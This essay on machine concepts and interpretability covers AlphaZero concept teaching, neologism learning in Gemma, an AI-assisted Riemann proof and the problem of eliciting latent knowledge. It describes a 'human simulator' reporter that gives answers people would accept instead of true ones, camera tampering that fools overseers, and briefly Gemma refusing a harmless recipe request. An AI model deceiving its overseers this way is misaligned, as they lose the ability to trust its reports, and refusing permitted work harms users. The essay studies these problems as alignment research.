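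A sparse autoencoder, a common tool for studying neural networks, tries to rebuild a network's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers then try to name each feature by looking at what makes it active. The tool assumes that concepts are rarely active and that they add together, so what it fails to rebuild could include noise or an ordinary human concept that the network stored in some other way. The size of this remainder is therefore a poor measure of how foreign the network's concepts are. Foreign concepts may also be hidden among the named features, because a familiar name, like the engineer's label "mass", can fit every case that anybody examined and still be wrong in others.

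### Models that learned from people

The text models that Jha and colleagues translated between so well had all learned from human writing. They may resemble one another because the world has a structure that any good learner will find. If the world offers few candidates for each concept, as in Norton's sparse spaces, separate learners should often settle on the same ones. Or the models may be alike because human writers had already divided the world into categories. Two chemists taught by Stahl's followers in different countries would have had very similar concepts of phlogiston, and a perfect translation between them would have been no evidence that phlogiston existed. The weaker results with CLIP fit the second explanation slightly better, though CLIP also differs from the text models in other ways.

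*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect shared experience to make concepts easier to explain. An English speaker can tell a Chinese speaker what "horse" means with just the Chinese word, because both have encountered horses and sorted them in the same way. Explaining it to people who have never seen a horse would take a long description of its anatomy and behaviour. A model trained on our books shares, in a sense, some of our experience. The SmartVault's predictor learned from camera footage and the movements of machinery, so there is less reason to expect that its concepts can be explained to us briefly.

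Even a model that starts with human concepts may come to surpass people by drawing distinctions they have never needed. Similarity scores could easily fail to show these distinctions. For example, across a thousand household objects, the correlation between invariant mass and relativistic mass would be so close to 1 that no one could measure the difference.

A more informative experiment would compare two models, trained separately on something other than human writing, on problems where both do better than people. If a translator between them still worked, the models' new concepts would probably reflect something in the problems rather than accidents of training, though people might still have no words for them.

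## Teaching people concepts that a machine has and they lack

Kuhn thought that people can learn a concept they cannot translate. But to teach people a concept from a neural network, a teacher first has to find it using only the network's activations and behaviour, and then work out how to show it to them. Researchers have done both in chess.

### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing only against itself and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that the program uses but people do not, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

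The researchers started with two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training. The stronger was 75 points ahead on the Elo scale, which rates chess players, so it should score about 61 per cent against the weaker. They kept positions where the two versions preferred different moves, since the program had probably learned the ideas behind those moves late.

AlphaZero has a network that suggests moves and a search that tries out sequences of moves and replies. From a position of this kind, Schut and colleagues took the sequence the search preferred and a worse one it had also considered. Write $z_t^+$ for the network's activations after $t$ moves of the preferred sequence, and $z_t^-$ for those after $t$ moves of the other. They looked for a list of numbers $v$ such that

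$$v \cdot z_t^+ > v \cdot z_t^-$$

at every step, so that $v$ measures something the preferred plan has more of throughout. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Many choices of $v$ will usually work, so they used a method that favours lists consisting mostly of zeros. Any other position where the same inequality holds then serves as an example of the concept.

Most of these candidates were no use, because they fitted a single position or restated something players already knew. To find the teachable ones, Schut and colleagues used earlier versions of AlphaZero as pupils. For each concept, they chose a version that agreed with the finished program on fewer than a fifth of the examples, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. Training on a good concept's examples should help the pupil more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This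 stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

The next test was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and found the main patterns of activation in each. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns could reconstruct it more accurately than the same number of human ones, however many they used. This removed another 27.1 per cent of what remained, leaving

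$$0.024 \times 0.729 \approx 0.017,$$

or fewer than 2 candidates in 100. The novelty test compares what people have played, not what they know, so an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use could pass as new.

### What the grandmasters learned

All four grandmasters had won world championship titles, in classical, blitz or women's chess. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. They first tried four puzzles per concept without being told what the concepts were. Then they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, with no explanation in words. Finally they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move.

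| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Together | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. The 13 changes are whole numbers that add up to 11, and with this pattern of rises and falls their standard error must be at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the 7 their figure would give, though it is still unlikely to be due to chance.

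The cause of the gain is harder to determine, because the grandmasters may just have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with world champions, who look for strange moves anyway. They compared their pupil network with one trained on random positions, but made no such comparison with people. They present the study only as a proof of concept.

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn move weakens Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and have the better position. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of White's own king.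 The grandmaster called this plan "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before training and two afterwards.

Schut and colleagues admit that it is not obvious what the two puzzles have in common. Their best description is roughly "using an opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims", which would fit much of ordinary chess. So the grandmaster may have learned to use a concept that nobody can yet define. Kuhn's physics students also learn "force" largely from examples, but their teachers already have the concept and can notice when a student has picked up a different one.

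The thirteen concepts are also weak evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because each had already passed a test of teachability. A concept that no person could learn would probably never have reached a grandmaster.

### New words for machine concepts

A grandmaster who has learned one of these concepts still has no name for it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words, both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that they want machines to follow. They accept that a long description in existing words might convey the same concept. But it would be tiresome to describe a house every time you mentioned one, and without the word people could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a weaker claim than Kuhn's, since it implies that new words are convenient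 but not indispensable.

A new word also discourages people from assuming that they already understand the concept, as the engineer did who trusted a variable labelled "mass". Researchers found a unit in a language model that responded to whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would rather give its concept a new name, to remind people that it probably differs from human sentiment.

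A language model represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, the word's embedding. To teach the model a new word $w$, researchers add an embedding $E_w$ and put the word into requests such as "Give me a $w$ answer". Each request $x$ comes with a response $y_c$ that shows the concept and a response $y_r$ that does not. Training then adjusts the new embedding to make the first kind of response more likely than the second:

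$$\min_{E_w}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that falls as the model comes to prefer $y_c$. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

Two of their three tests taught human concepts to Gemma, a Google language model. One new word made it keep to a requested length more often, and another made its answers more varied. Without the second word, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7 when asked repeatedly to guess a number from 1 to 9, so 100 guesses gave it only about a 20 per cent chance of matching a number chosen at random. If it had guessed each number with equal probability, ten guesses would have given it a 69 per cent chance. With the second word, Gemma needed far fewer guesses.

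The third word stood for a concept of the model's rather than a human one. Gemma scored its own responses, and the researchers trained a word for "good" on those it had scored highest and lowest. Asked for responses that were "extremely good" in this sense, it produced ones that it scored at 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 for "extremely not good". When asked for an "extremely not good" response to a request for a tiramisu recipe, it refused. This hints that the model counts refusing as bad, but the researchers had to read the responses to learn that.

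Asking the model what the word means would be quicker. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers, and asked a newer Gemma to describe them. They checked each description by putting it in the request in place of the word and measuring whether the responses changed in the same way. On average, the new words produced 92 per cent of the intended change, descriptions compiled from the model's answers produced 83 per cent, and the first synonym it offered produced only 25 per cent.

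Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that made it answer in one sentence. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", its average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that has the right effect on models but would not convey the concept to people.

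Other synonyms had hardly any effect. One word made the model use "like" about once in every eleven words, yet the model offered "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single" as synonyms, which would have badly misled anyone who trusted them. The researchers had initialized that word's embedding with the one for "single", so the synonyms seem to reflect that starting point rather than the meaning the word acquired in training.

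Replacing the word with its description tests whether the description works on the model, but not whether a person who reads the description could predict what the model will do. "Lack" passes the first test and would probably fail the second. Hewitt and colleagues did not test whether people understood the words. One such test would give people the description and ask them to pick out, from each pair of unseen responses, the one the model had produced with the word.

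Machines can also misunderstand people. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites an earlier finding that machine translation scores fell by nearly half, on average, when researchers replaced one word of a sentence with a recently coined near-synonym.

A new word for a machine's concept is like the placeholders in Carey's account of learning, because people can use it before they know what it stands for. Children learning about density eventually find their mistakes by weighing things, but people learning the machine's concept may have no comparable way to check their understanding.

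### A proof that came before its explanation

In mathematics, people have now had to accept a major result before they could explain it. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the function

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \dots,$$

which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers $s$. Apart from known zeros at $-2, -4, -6$ and so on, the hypothesis places every zero of the function on the line where the real part of $s$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}$. It follows that the number of primes up to $x$ stays close to a standard estimate, with an error of at most a constant times $\sqrt{x}\log x$.

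On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's AI model Claude had proved the hypothesis. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) describe the release as some 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The next day, Lean's developers and the maintainers of its mathematical library certified that the code proved the standard statement of the hypothesis. That statement is short and uses terms that mathematicians already had, so they could confirm what the code had proved without following the proof. Many theorems that had assumed the hypothesis immediately became unconditional.

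The mathematicians Hadari and Koberda say that the community could at that moment justify accepting the theorem. They call explaining why the argument works, which of its ideas matter and where else they might lead "a further mathematical undertaking". They distinguish a community's ability to check such a long derivation from its ability to extract ideas that mathematicians can teach and use.

Reading 17 million lines of proof at one line a second would take 197 days without sleep, while a later version of 76,000 lines would take 21 hours. A shorter proof gives people a better chance of finding the main ideas, though it may not explain them. A single line of Lean can tell the computer to search for several missing steps, which shortens the proof but hides steps a reader might want to see.

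Earlier in 2026, Claude produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. Mathematicians had understood a proof of that theorem since the 1990s. Kevin Buzzard, who had a five-year grant to do the same job, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. By contrast, mathematicians have a checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that they do not yet understand.

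This difficulty also arises without machines. The slides *Lean*, from the site of Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, point out that no one person holds in mind the whole classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages. They name comprehension as the real bottleneck in mathematics, and suggest that AI can help by explaining formal proofs in ordinary language. People have begun this work too. Hadari and Koberda report that after OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written manuscripts in October 2026, mathematicians responded with seminars, expositions of their own and attempts to generalise the results.

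### Translating between communities of mathematicians

Hadari and Koberda also propose an experiment that would set up many isolated communities of AI mathematicians, with different starting vocabularies, rules of reasoning and computing power, to see which concepts keep turning up. A concept such as a group, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry, might appear in nearly all of them or be peculiar to human history. To count its appearances, researchers would first have to recognise it in an unfamiliar language.

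For this they define a partial translation. Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the languages of two communities, and let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the parts of them that the translation covers. A partial translation is a pair of maps

$$\tau_{12}: D_1 \to \text{Form}(L_2), \qquad \tau_{21}: D_2 \to \text{Form}(L_1),$$

where $\text{Form}(L)$ is the set of formulas of $L$. It should preserve what follows from what. If $\Gamma$ is a set of premises and $\varphi$ a conclusion, then

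$$\Gamma \vdash_1 \varphi \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \tau_{12}(\Gamma) \vdash_2 \tau_{12}(\varphi),$$

where $\vdash_1$ and $\vdash_2$ mean "proves" by the rules of each community. The same must hold in the other direction, and translating a formula there and back should give something provably equivalent to the original. Because $D_1$ can be less than the whole of $L_1$, the definition leaves room for the local failures of translation that Kuhn described.

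Defining translation as a mapping that preserves inferences also permits some odd dictionaries. In plane projective geometry, any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet in exactly one point. If you swap "point" and "line" throughout a theorem, you get another theorem. So if two communities both study this geometry, a translation between them can take "point" to "point" or "point" to "line" and satisfy the definition either way. Geometers find this useful because both dictionaries turn theorems into theorems. But the vault's owner needs "diamond" to refer to the actual diamond, and preserving inferences does not guarantee that.

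The definition leaves out things that matter to understanding. Two communities could prove equivalent theorems while relying on different examples, conjectures and ideas of what is central, and Hadari and Koberda note that matching the theorems would not capture these differences. Kuhn made a similar complaint about paraphrases of Priestley. A search for a translation can also fail because the translator runs out of time or computing power, so failure would not prove that two concepts differ. Any system that judged the match would also use its own language and standards to do so.

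### Whether anyone can check the lesson

Chess and mathematics are good fields for trying to teach people a machine's concepts because people can quickly find out whether they are right. A grandmaster can test a new idea by playing it out from another position. A mathematician who thinks they have found the key idea in the Riemann proof can use it to prove something else and check the result in Lean. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because ideas at the frontiers of science and medicine are harder to validate.

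Carter, in *The Legibility Problem* (2026), adds that a chess program cannot change how the pieces move, whereas a powerful scientific AI might change the concepts scientists use to describe the world. He also cites metformin, a diabetes drug that people have taken for over 70 years although nobody fully understands how it works. Trials could show that it helped, so doctors did not need to wait for an explanation.

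But suppose an AI proposes a new classification of diabetes in terms that doctors have to learn from examples. A trial of treatments based on it could take years. If the trial failed, the classification might be wrong, or the doctors might have learned a slightly different one. In chess, a few more puzzles would help to distinguish between these two explanations.

The vault's owner has a harder problem, because more examples from easy cases would not show whether the owner had learned the predictor's concept of tampering or one that matches it only in those cases, and nobody knows the answer in the hard cases. Carter wants people to build AI systems that explain discoveries, as a "translation layer" between human and AI science. If people trained such a system by rewarding explanations they found clear, it could learn to explain the wrong concept clearly, much as the human simulator learns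 to give answers that people would accept.

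## Answering a question in old words from a newer theory

An owner who has not learned the predictor's concepts still needs an answer in familiar words. In each of the historical cases, a short and truthful answer would have misled the person asking:

| What happened to the term | Case | What a plain answer gets wrong | A better form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists dropped it | Phlogiston, caloric | "None" is true everywhere and gives a false idea of this jar or kettle | Say that the substance doesn't exist, then say how this jar or kettle will behave |
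| It changed meaning | Mass | The right figure gives wrong predictions when put into the old law | Give the figure and say which old rules fail |
| It split into several concepts | Species | One total hides a choice of definition | Say which parts of the answer depend on the definition |
| Two concepts replaced it | Heat | "Yes" and "no" are each wrong about half of what the asker expects | Describe a test for each quantity |
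| It has several rival descriptions | Spin | "Yes" or "no" takes a side that no experiment has settled | Predict the next result, and say which description anything further relies on |

Most of the better answers tell the asker what to expect from something they can observe. To choose such an answer, a reporter has to predict what the asker would conclude from each possible answer. A human simulator also predicts people's conclusions, but it reports them as the truth. A good reporter would use the same ability to find false conclusions and correct them.

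Christiano and colleagues discuss people who think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and an AI that attributes flu to viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because something real made them ill together and these people call it "miasma". If someone poisoned the guests one by one, the AI should say there was no miasma, even though the illnesses looked the same. Christiano and colleagues would not reject a training method for getting this case wrong, because the old concept is too vague for unambiguous statements. A bare "yes" could still mislead the host, because airing the room helps against flu, as the miasma theory suggests, but perfuming it does not.

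### The jade in the vault

The post that warned of scrambled dictionaries also has an example in which the owner doesn't know that there is anything more to ask. The year is 1763, and the vault holds a lump of jade. Mineralogists will not discover for another century that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The lump is jadeite, which is what the owner really needs, for reasons nobody yet understands. The system is considering a plan that would turn it into nephrite. (This is fanciful chemistry, since jadeite contains sodium and aluminium where nephrite has mostly calcium and magnesium.)

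If the owner asks whether the jade will still be in the vault, "yes" is correct, because people in 1763 call both minerals jade. It is also a lossy answer, meaning that it is correct in the asker's vocabulary but leaves out a distinction that would have mattered to them. Even a perfect direct translator could give such an answer. The owner has no reason to ask a follow-up, because the question does not seem ambiguous to them.

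Ideally, the reporter would teach the owner the difference between the minerals. Failing that, the post proposes that it should say "yes" and add a warning that the answer leaves out something the owner has no concepts for. To decide when a warning is needed, the reporter would follow these steps:

1. List the ways in which people might later refine the words in the question, in enough detail to capture everything relevant that the predictor represents. Give each refinement a weight, perhaps according to how likely people are to adopt it.
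2. For each possible answer, work out how true it would be under each refinement, from 0 to 1.
3. Calculate the variance of those values.
4. If the variance is high, give the best answer in the owner's present vocabulary, with the warning. If it is low for every possible answer, give the one with the highest average value and no warning.

With weights $w_i$ that add up to 1 and truth values $t_i$, the average and variance are

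$$\bar{t} = \sum_i w_i t_i, \qquad \text{Var} = \sum_i w_i (t_i - \bar{t})^2.$$

Suppose people are equally likely to keep "jade" for both minerals or to restrict it to jadeite. If the plan turns the stone into nephrite, "yes" has the value 1 under the first refinement and 0 under the second. The average is 0.5, and the variance is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-0.5)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0-0.5)^2 = 0.25,$$

which is the highest possible for values between 0 and 1. The reporter gives the warning. If the plan leaves the stone alone, both values are 1, the variance is 0 and no warning is needed.

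This method distinguishes a vague word from an uncertain future. If another plan leaves the mineral unchanged but gives a thief an even chance of taking it, "yes" has the value 0.5 under both refinements. The average is again 0.5, but the variance is 0, so the reporter can say that the chances are even without suggesting that the owner lacks a concept.

### Which refinements to count

The result depends heavily on the weights. In fact, people went on using "jade" for both minerals. A model that foresaw this with 99 per cent confidence would get a variance of only

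$$0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099,$$

and would probably give no warning, although the owner would lose the jadeite all the same. A better forecast of how people will use a word can therefore make the reporter less helpful. We could instead weight each refinement by how much the owner would care about it, but the reporter would then have to know how the owner would feel about minerals the owner has never heard of.

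A very long list of refinements causes the opposite problem. A chair loses a few atoms whenever somebody sits on it, so under a strict enough refinement of "the same chair", it becomes a different chair each time. The post acknowledges that it is hard to decide which of the predictor's information is relevant, and that counting all of it would be excessive.

Its author also worries that warnings will become constant as models improve, since a better predictor will draw more distinctions that people lack. The owner would then have to either approve plans despite the warnings, which means trusting the predictor blindly, or reject them all and keep only plans that human experts understand and could have supplied themselves. Sorting the warnings by variance would not help much, because variance measures how evenly the refinements divide, not how much is at stake.

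Sometimes a warning would also give the wrong reason. The rival descriptions of quantum mechanics disagree about where an atom was before anyone measured it, so an answer to that question could have a high variance even if the predictor knows no more about it than the owner does.

In the jade case, a reporter could give the owner something more useful than a warning. Nephrite is about a tenth less dense than jadeite, so the reporter could say, "You will still call the stone jade, but it will weigh about a tenth less for its size than it does now." The owner could check this in 1763 with a balance and a bowl of water, and would then have a reason to ask what else had changed.

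### The water and the moonshine

Instead of giving warnings, a reporter could work out how people will eventually refine their words and answer in the refined sense. The post argues against this with another example. The vault holds a bottle of moonshine, a home-distilled spirit, in a period when people don't distinguish moonshine from water and call both "water". A robber swaps it for a bottle of H2O. The owner asks whether there is a bottle of water in the vault:

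| | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Answer if "water" means either liquid | Yes | Yes |
| Answer if "water" means only H2O | No | Yes |
| Is the owner's drink there? | Yes | No |

A reporter that used the modern meaning without saying so would alarm the owner while the moonshine was safe and reassure the owner once it was gone. Both answers would be true in modern English. Because the word is familiar, the owner would have no reason to suspect a misunderstanding, like the engineer with the variable labelled "mass".

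The variance test might not catch the robbery either. After the swap, "yes" has the value 1 under both meanings in the table, so the variance is 0. The test gives a warning only if somebody includes a third meaning, in which people will restrict "water" to the drink they had mostly been calling by that name, which in this vault was moonshine. With equal weights, the values 1, 1 and 0 have a variance of about 0.22. Putnam's account of reference gives a reason to include that meaning, but a person who thought only of modern English could easily miss it.

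It would be safer to ask about the bottle's history, as Christiano and colleagues do with the chair that somebody swaps for a lookalike. After the swap, "It is the same bottle, and nobody has touched it" is false whatever "water" means. "Nothing has happened to it" would also be false of the jade, and the owner can understand that without knowing any mineralogy.

They apply the same idea to an AI that makes a strawberry from scratch. They don't expect a reporter to say whether the result is really a strawberry, because people have never decided exactly which arrangements of atoms count as one. But the reporter should not say that somebody picked it from a plant. If the AI made the plant too, the owner can ask where the plant came from, and so on back to a plant that was growing before the AI did anything unusual. The answers will also include harmless events, such as somebody dusting the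 jade, but the owner can understand and dismiss those.

### Whether a machine could extend our concepts for us

A reporter would need fewer warnings if it could learn how to apply people's concepts in hard cases from their answers in easy ones. Some alignment researchers suspect that no automatic method can do this safely. They imagine a method that guarantees two things about the reporter it produces. The reporter never says "yes" when the truth is "no", although it may say "no" when the truth is "yes". It also correctly says "yes" in at least one case outside the easy cases people trained it on.

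Call the easy set $E_0$. The trainers can add the newly answered cases to get a larger set $E_1$, train again on that, and continue:

$$E_0 \subset E_1 \subset E_2 \subset \dots$$

If they can always find a suitable predictor for the next round, a method guaranteed to go slightly beyond its training data could, in principle, be repeated until it answers every case.

The researchers find that hard to believe, because people extend their concepts to suit their purposes. At a paragliding event, the organisers distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. When a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence, they had to decide how to treat them. A machine could not have learned what the organisers wanted from labels for ordinary pilots.

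In another of their examples, an operation turns a pet dog into its mirror image. All its organs would work, but it would starve because the molecules in ordinary food would have the wrong handedness for its body. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original, and turning either the dog or the diamond around would do no harm. A reporter would have to identify which of these changes matter to the owner, and the researchers doubt that it could learn this from labels on ordinary dogs and diamonds.

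Critics have replied that repeating the training cannot create information. More rounds can settle a hard case only if the original labels already determine the answer, and then the rounds are just a slow way to work it out. The researchers accept this, but say it leaves open how much information the original labels contain. Critics also point out that real guarantees fall short of certainty. If each round has an independent 1 per cent chance of adding a wrong "yes", the chance of completing 100 rounds without one is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent.

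Another reply is that a reporter doesn't have to answer every question. If a plan would take the diamond apart and rebuild it from the same atoms, the reporter could answer that it's ambiguous whether the diamond is still there, and the system could look for a plan where the answer is a clear "yes". This seems right for the vault, where there should usually be a plan that leaves the diamond alone. It also weakens the argument that such a method is impossible, which the researchers haven't formally proved.

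But the reporter would still have to recognise the ambiguous cases, and the dog's owner would see nothing ambiguous in "Is the dog healthy?" Considering the owner's expectations would help. An owner who hears that the dog is healthy expects it to live on ordinary dog food, and a predictor that accurately modelled the operation could predict that this dog won't.

### Calling it chance

Christiano and colleagues ask for less than the jade post. They want correct answers only to questions that already mean something to the person asking and would have a clear answer for anyone who understood the situation. They would accept an AI that attributed events beyond human understanding to chance, where "chance" covers everything that people don't model and treat as noise. It might be better for the AI to say that something "beyond my ken" had happened, but they don't think the difference matters much.

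For example, suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number from 1 to 10, and he says 7. If tiny machines in his brain had caused that answer by influencing a neuron, "it was random" would still be an acceptable explanation, because nobody expects a better one. Suppose she then asks him for the capital of France, and he says "Paris" only because a machine has replaced the part of his brain that remembers such things. It would be wrong to say that he answered from what he learned at school, because Alice's picture of the world includes remembering.

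They think this may be enough for safety. If AI systems can protect people and give them time to become wiser, people can leave the harder questions to their future selves. By this standard, a plain "yes" to the owner of the jade might be acceptable. This answer is reasonable if the owner's descendants can find more jadeite once they know they need it, but less so if the vault held the last of it.

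People may also use the word "chance" for something that somebody planned. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement, chosen so skilfully that a viewer decides five years later to devote their time to making paperclips. Nothing in those five years looks wrong to the viewer. They propose comparing many futures that looked equally good beforehand, each with a different advertisement. If the viewer ends up devoted to paperclips in only one of them, that is a reason to distrust that future, even if nobody can explain how the advertisement worked. They call this their current best guess and say that formalizing it would be very complicated.

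## Where scientific revolutions are a poor guide to machines

We can answer Lavoisier usefully because we know what he believed about heat and what physicists learned later. Nobody has that kind of knowledge of an advanced AI model, and its picture of the world may not resemble a scientific theory.

Christiano and colleagues describe three ways in which a predictor's ontology could differ from ours. It could work at a lower level, representing atoms where people think of solid bodies. It could work at a higher level, for instance by forecasting society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes or wants. Or the mismatch could be "messy", meaning that people would not recognise the model's internal units as any kind of abstraction.

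They doubt that a real mismatch will resemble a deep change in physics, and think such a case would probably be one of the easier ones. Scientists could study how the new structures make up the old ones, as they did when they explained heat as the motion of molecules. It should then be fairly easy to tell the right translation from the wrong ones.

They worry most about the messy kind, in which a model might mix its beliefs about things with its habits of reasoning, or rely on a mass of correlations that has no levels. They point out that researchers recognise some of the structures inside large language models but fail to recognise many others, though the models may contain familiar concepts that researchers have yet to find.

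### Predicting planets without Newton

One experiment seems to have produced a messy mismatch in physics itself. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, which in Newton's theory is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, and searched for the formula that best fitted its outputs. For one sample of solar systems they got

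$$F \propto \sin\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right).$$

Four other samples gave four different formulas, none of which made any more sense.

The test may have been too harsh. A light planet's orbit hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the network could have learned little from the orbits about that mass, which it needed to calculate the force. The comparison system that did recover Newton's law received the masses directly.

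The training set-up also mattered. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, and had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that it had learned this poorly. They trained new networks on exact coordinates, adding noise to the past positions so that the networks would learn to cope with small errors. Then they varied how many past positions a network could use, and measured how accurately a simple linear formula could read two things from its activations (1 is perfect):

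| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network represented Newton's forces when it was given two positions. It predicted better when given a hundred, and it then represented ellipses, which Johannes Kepler had used to describe the planets' orbits before Newton explained them.

A network can appear to have learned no sensible physics when it has learned a different physics from the one researchers tested for. But Liu and colleagues knew to look for ellipses, and they acknowledge that this method only finds what someone thinks to look for. Unlike planetary orbits, which have at least two tidy descriptions, the behaviour of a crowd may not have any.

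### Knowledge that training finds more cheaply

Engineers train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors, and nobody needs to understand the adjustments. Scientists improve their understanding of the world through experiments and arguments they can follow. Christiano and colleagues see no reason why the two methods should yield the same knowledge for the same effort.

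Their example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a stronger version might cost much less than training a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. They want a way to get honest answers that adds little to the cost of training, because otherwise people will be tempted to skip it. If training a system to explain costs far more than training it to predict, scientists assisted by AI could not keep up with the predictor on such a small extra budget.

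This argument shows only that such a gap is possible. Christiano and colleagues allow that somebody might prove that groups of scientists can learn whatever gradient descent can. Still, it seems possible to find a result some time before understanding it.

If training finds better models than science does, perhaps people could adopt a model found by training. Christiano and colleagues call one proposal of this kind imitative generalization. Let $z$ be a change to people's picture of the world. The method searches for the $z$ that maximises

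$$\log P_H(z) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z).$$

The first term measures how plausible people find the change, and the second measures how well people who accepted it would predict each outcome $y_i$ from the situation $x_i$. People could not try out every candidate, so another network learns to imitate the predictions they would make.

Suppose every photograph labelled "husky" shows a dog on snow. "A husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog" and "a husky is any dog on white ground" fit the photographs equally well, so the second term does not distinguish between them. People find the first description much more plausible, so the method would choose it, and people could then recognise a husky on grass.

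The method could help the vault's owner if the best $z$ kept the concept of a diamond. It fails if the best $z$ discards all familiar concepts, because people who adopted that $z$ could not label cases for the reporter.

Christiano and colleagues compare translating a machine's beliefs into human terms to receiving the code of our universe from aliens who run it as a simulation. Discovering the rules through science might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the code and a screen showing ourselves walking around, we might match parts of the code to familiar things in a few years, and the right match might be obvious once we saw it. They don't want to rely on this because they cannot yet say how people would recognise the right match. Without a test for that, training might still produce a human simulator.

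### The record contains only theories that people understood

In every scientific revolution on record, people came to understand the new theory, because they had to devise it and teach it to one another. Suppose a hundred possible theories would predict chemistry well. Whether people can understand ninety of them or only five, the history books will contain only theories that people could understand. The ease with which students now learn about oxygen is therefore weak evidence that people could understand an AI's chemistry. The chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero had likewise already passed a test of teachability.

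One reply is that understanding comes in degrees. Physicists use and teach quantum mechanics without agreeing on what it describes. Carter points out that people often cannot fully follow the strongest chess programs' play, yet grandmasters who study it are stronger than any earlier generation. The chess example is encouraging, but chess players can test what they have learned by playing.

In 2026 there is still little evidence that machines have concepts people cannot learn. Carter describes AI agents that stopped using English on Moltbook, a social network for such agents, but he thinks the site is much closer to "AI slop" than to science. The Riemann proof is a better candidate, but by early December it had been available to mathematicians for only about two weeks.

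### Bilingual scientists and shared instruments

Priestley and Lavoisier could learn each other's vocabulary and heat the same red calx. McAllister (2026), in *Ontological Breakthroughs and Individuation of Phenomena in the Natural and Human Sciences*, argues that repeatable procedures like this allow scientists to replace an ontology completely, because scientists can use them to pick out a phenomenon before they know what it is. In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted reported that an electric current deflects a magnetic needle. André-Marie Ampère soon explained this with a law of force, and Michael Faraday later explained it with fields. By the 1880s the effect was part of a full theory of electromagnetism. Throughout these changes, anyone with a current and a needle could produce the same effect.

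The vault's owner and the predictor share the camera, but the owner worries that somebody has tampered with it. Independent instruments would help in many cases, and the owner could use them without understanding the predictor. They would not help if the tampering fooled them too. A language model might act as a bilingual between the owner and the predictor, but the owner would then need a reason to trust its translations.

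McAllister thinks that scholars who study human affairs cannot replace their ontology in the same way. Washing somebody or cutting their hair is a ritual only because of what the people involved take it to mean. Scholars who dropped those meanings from their theory could no longer tell which events were rituals.

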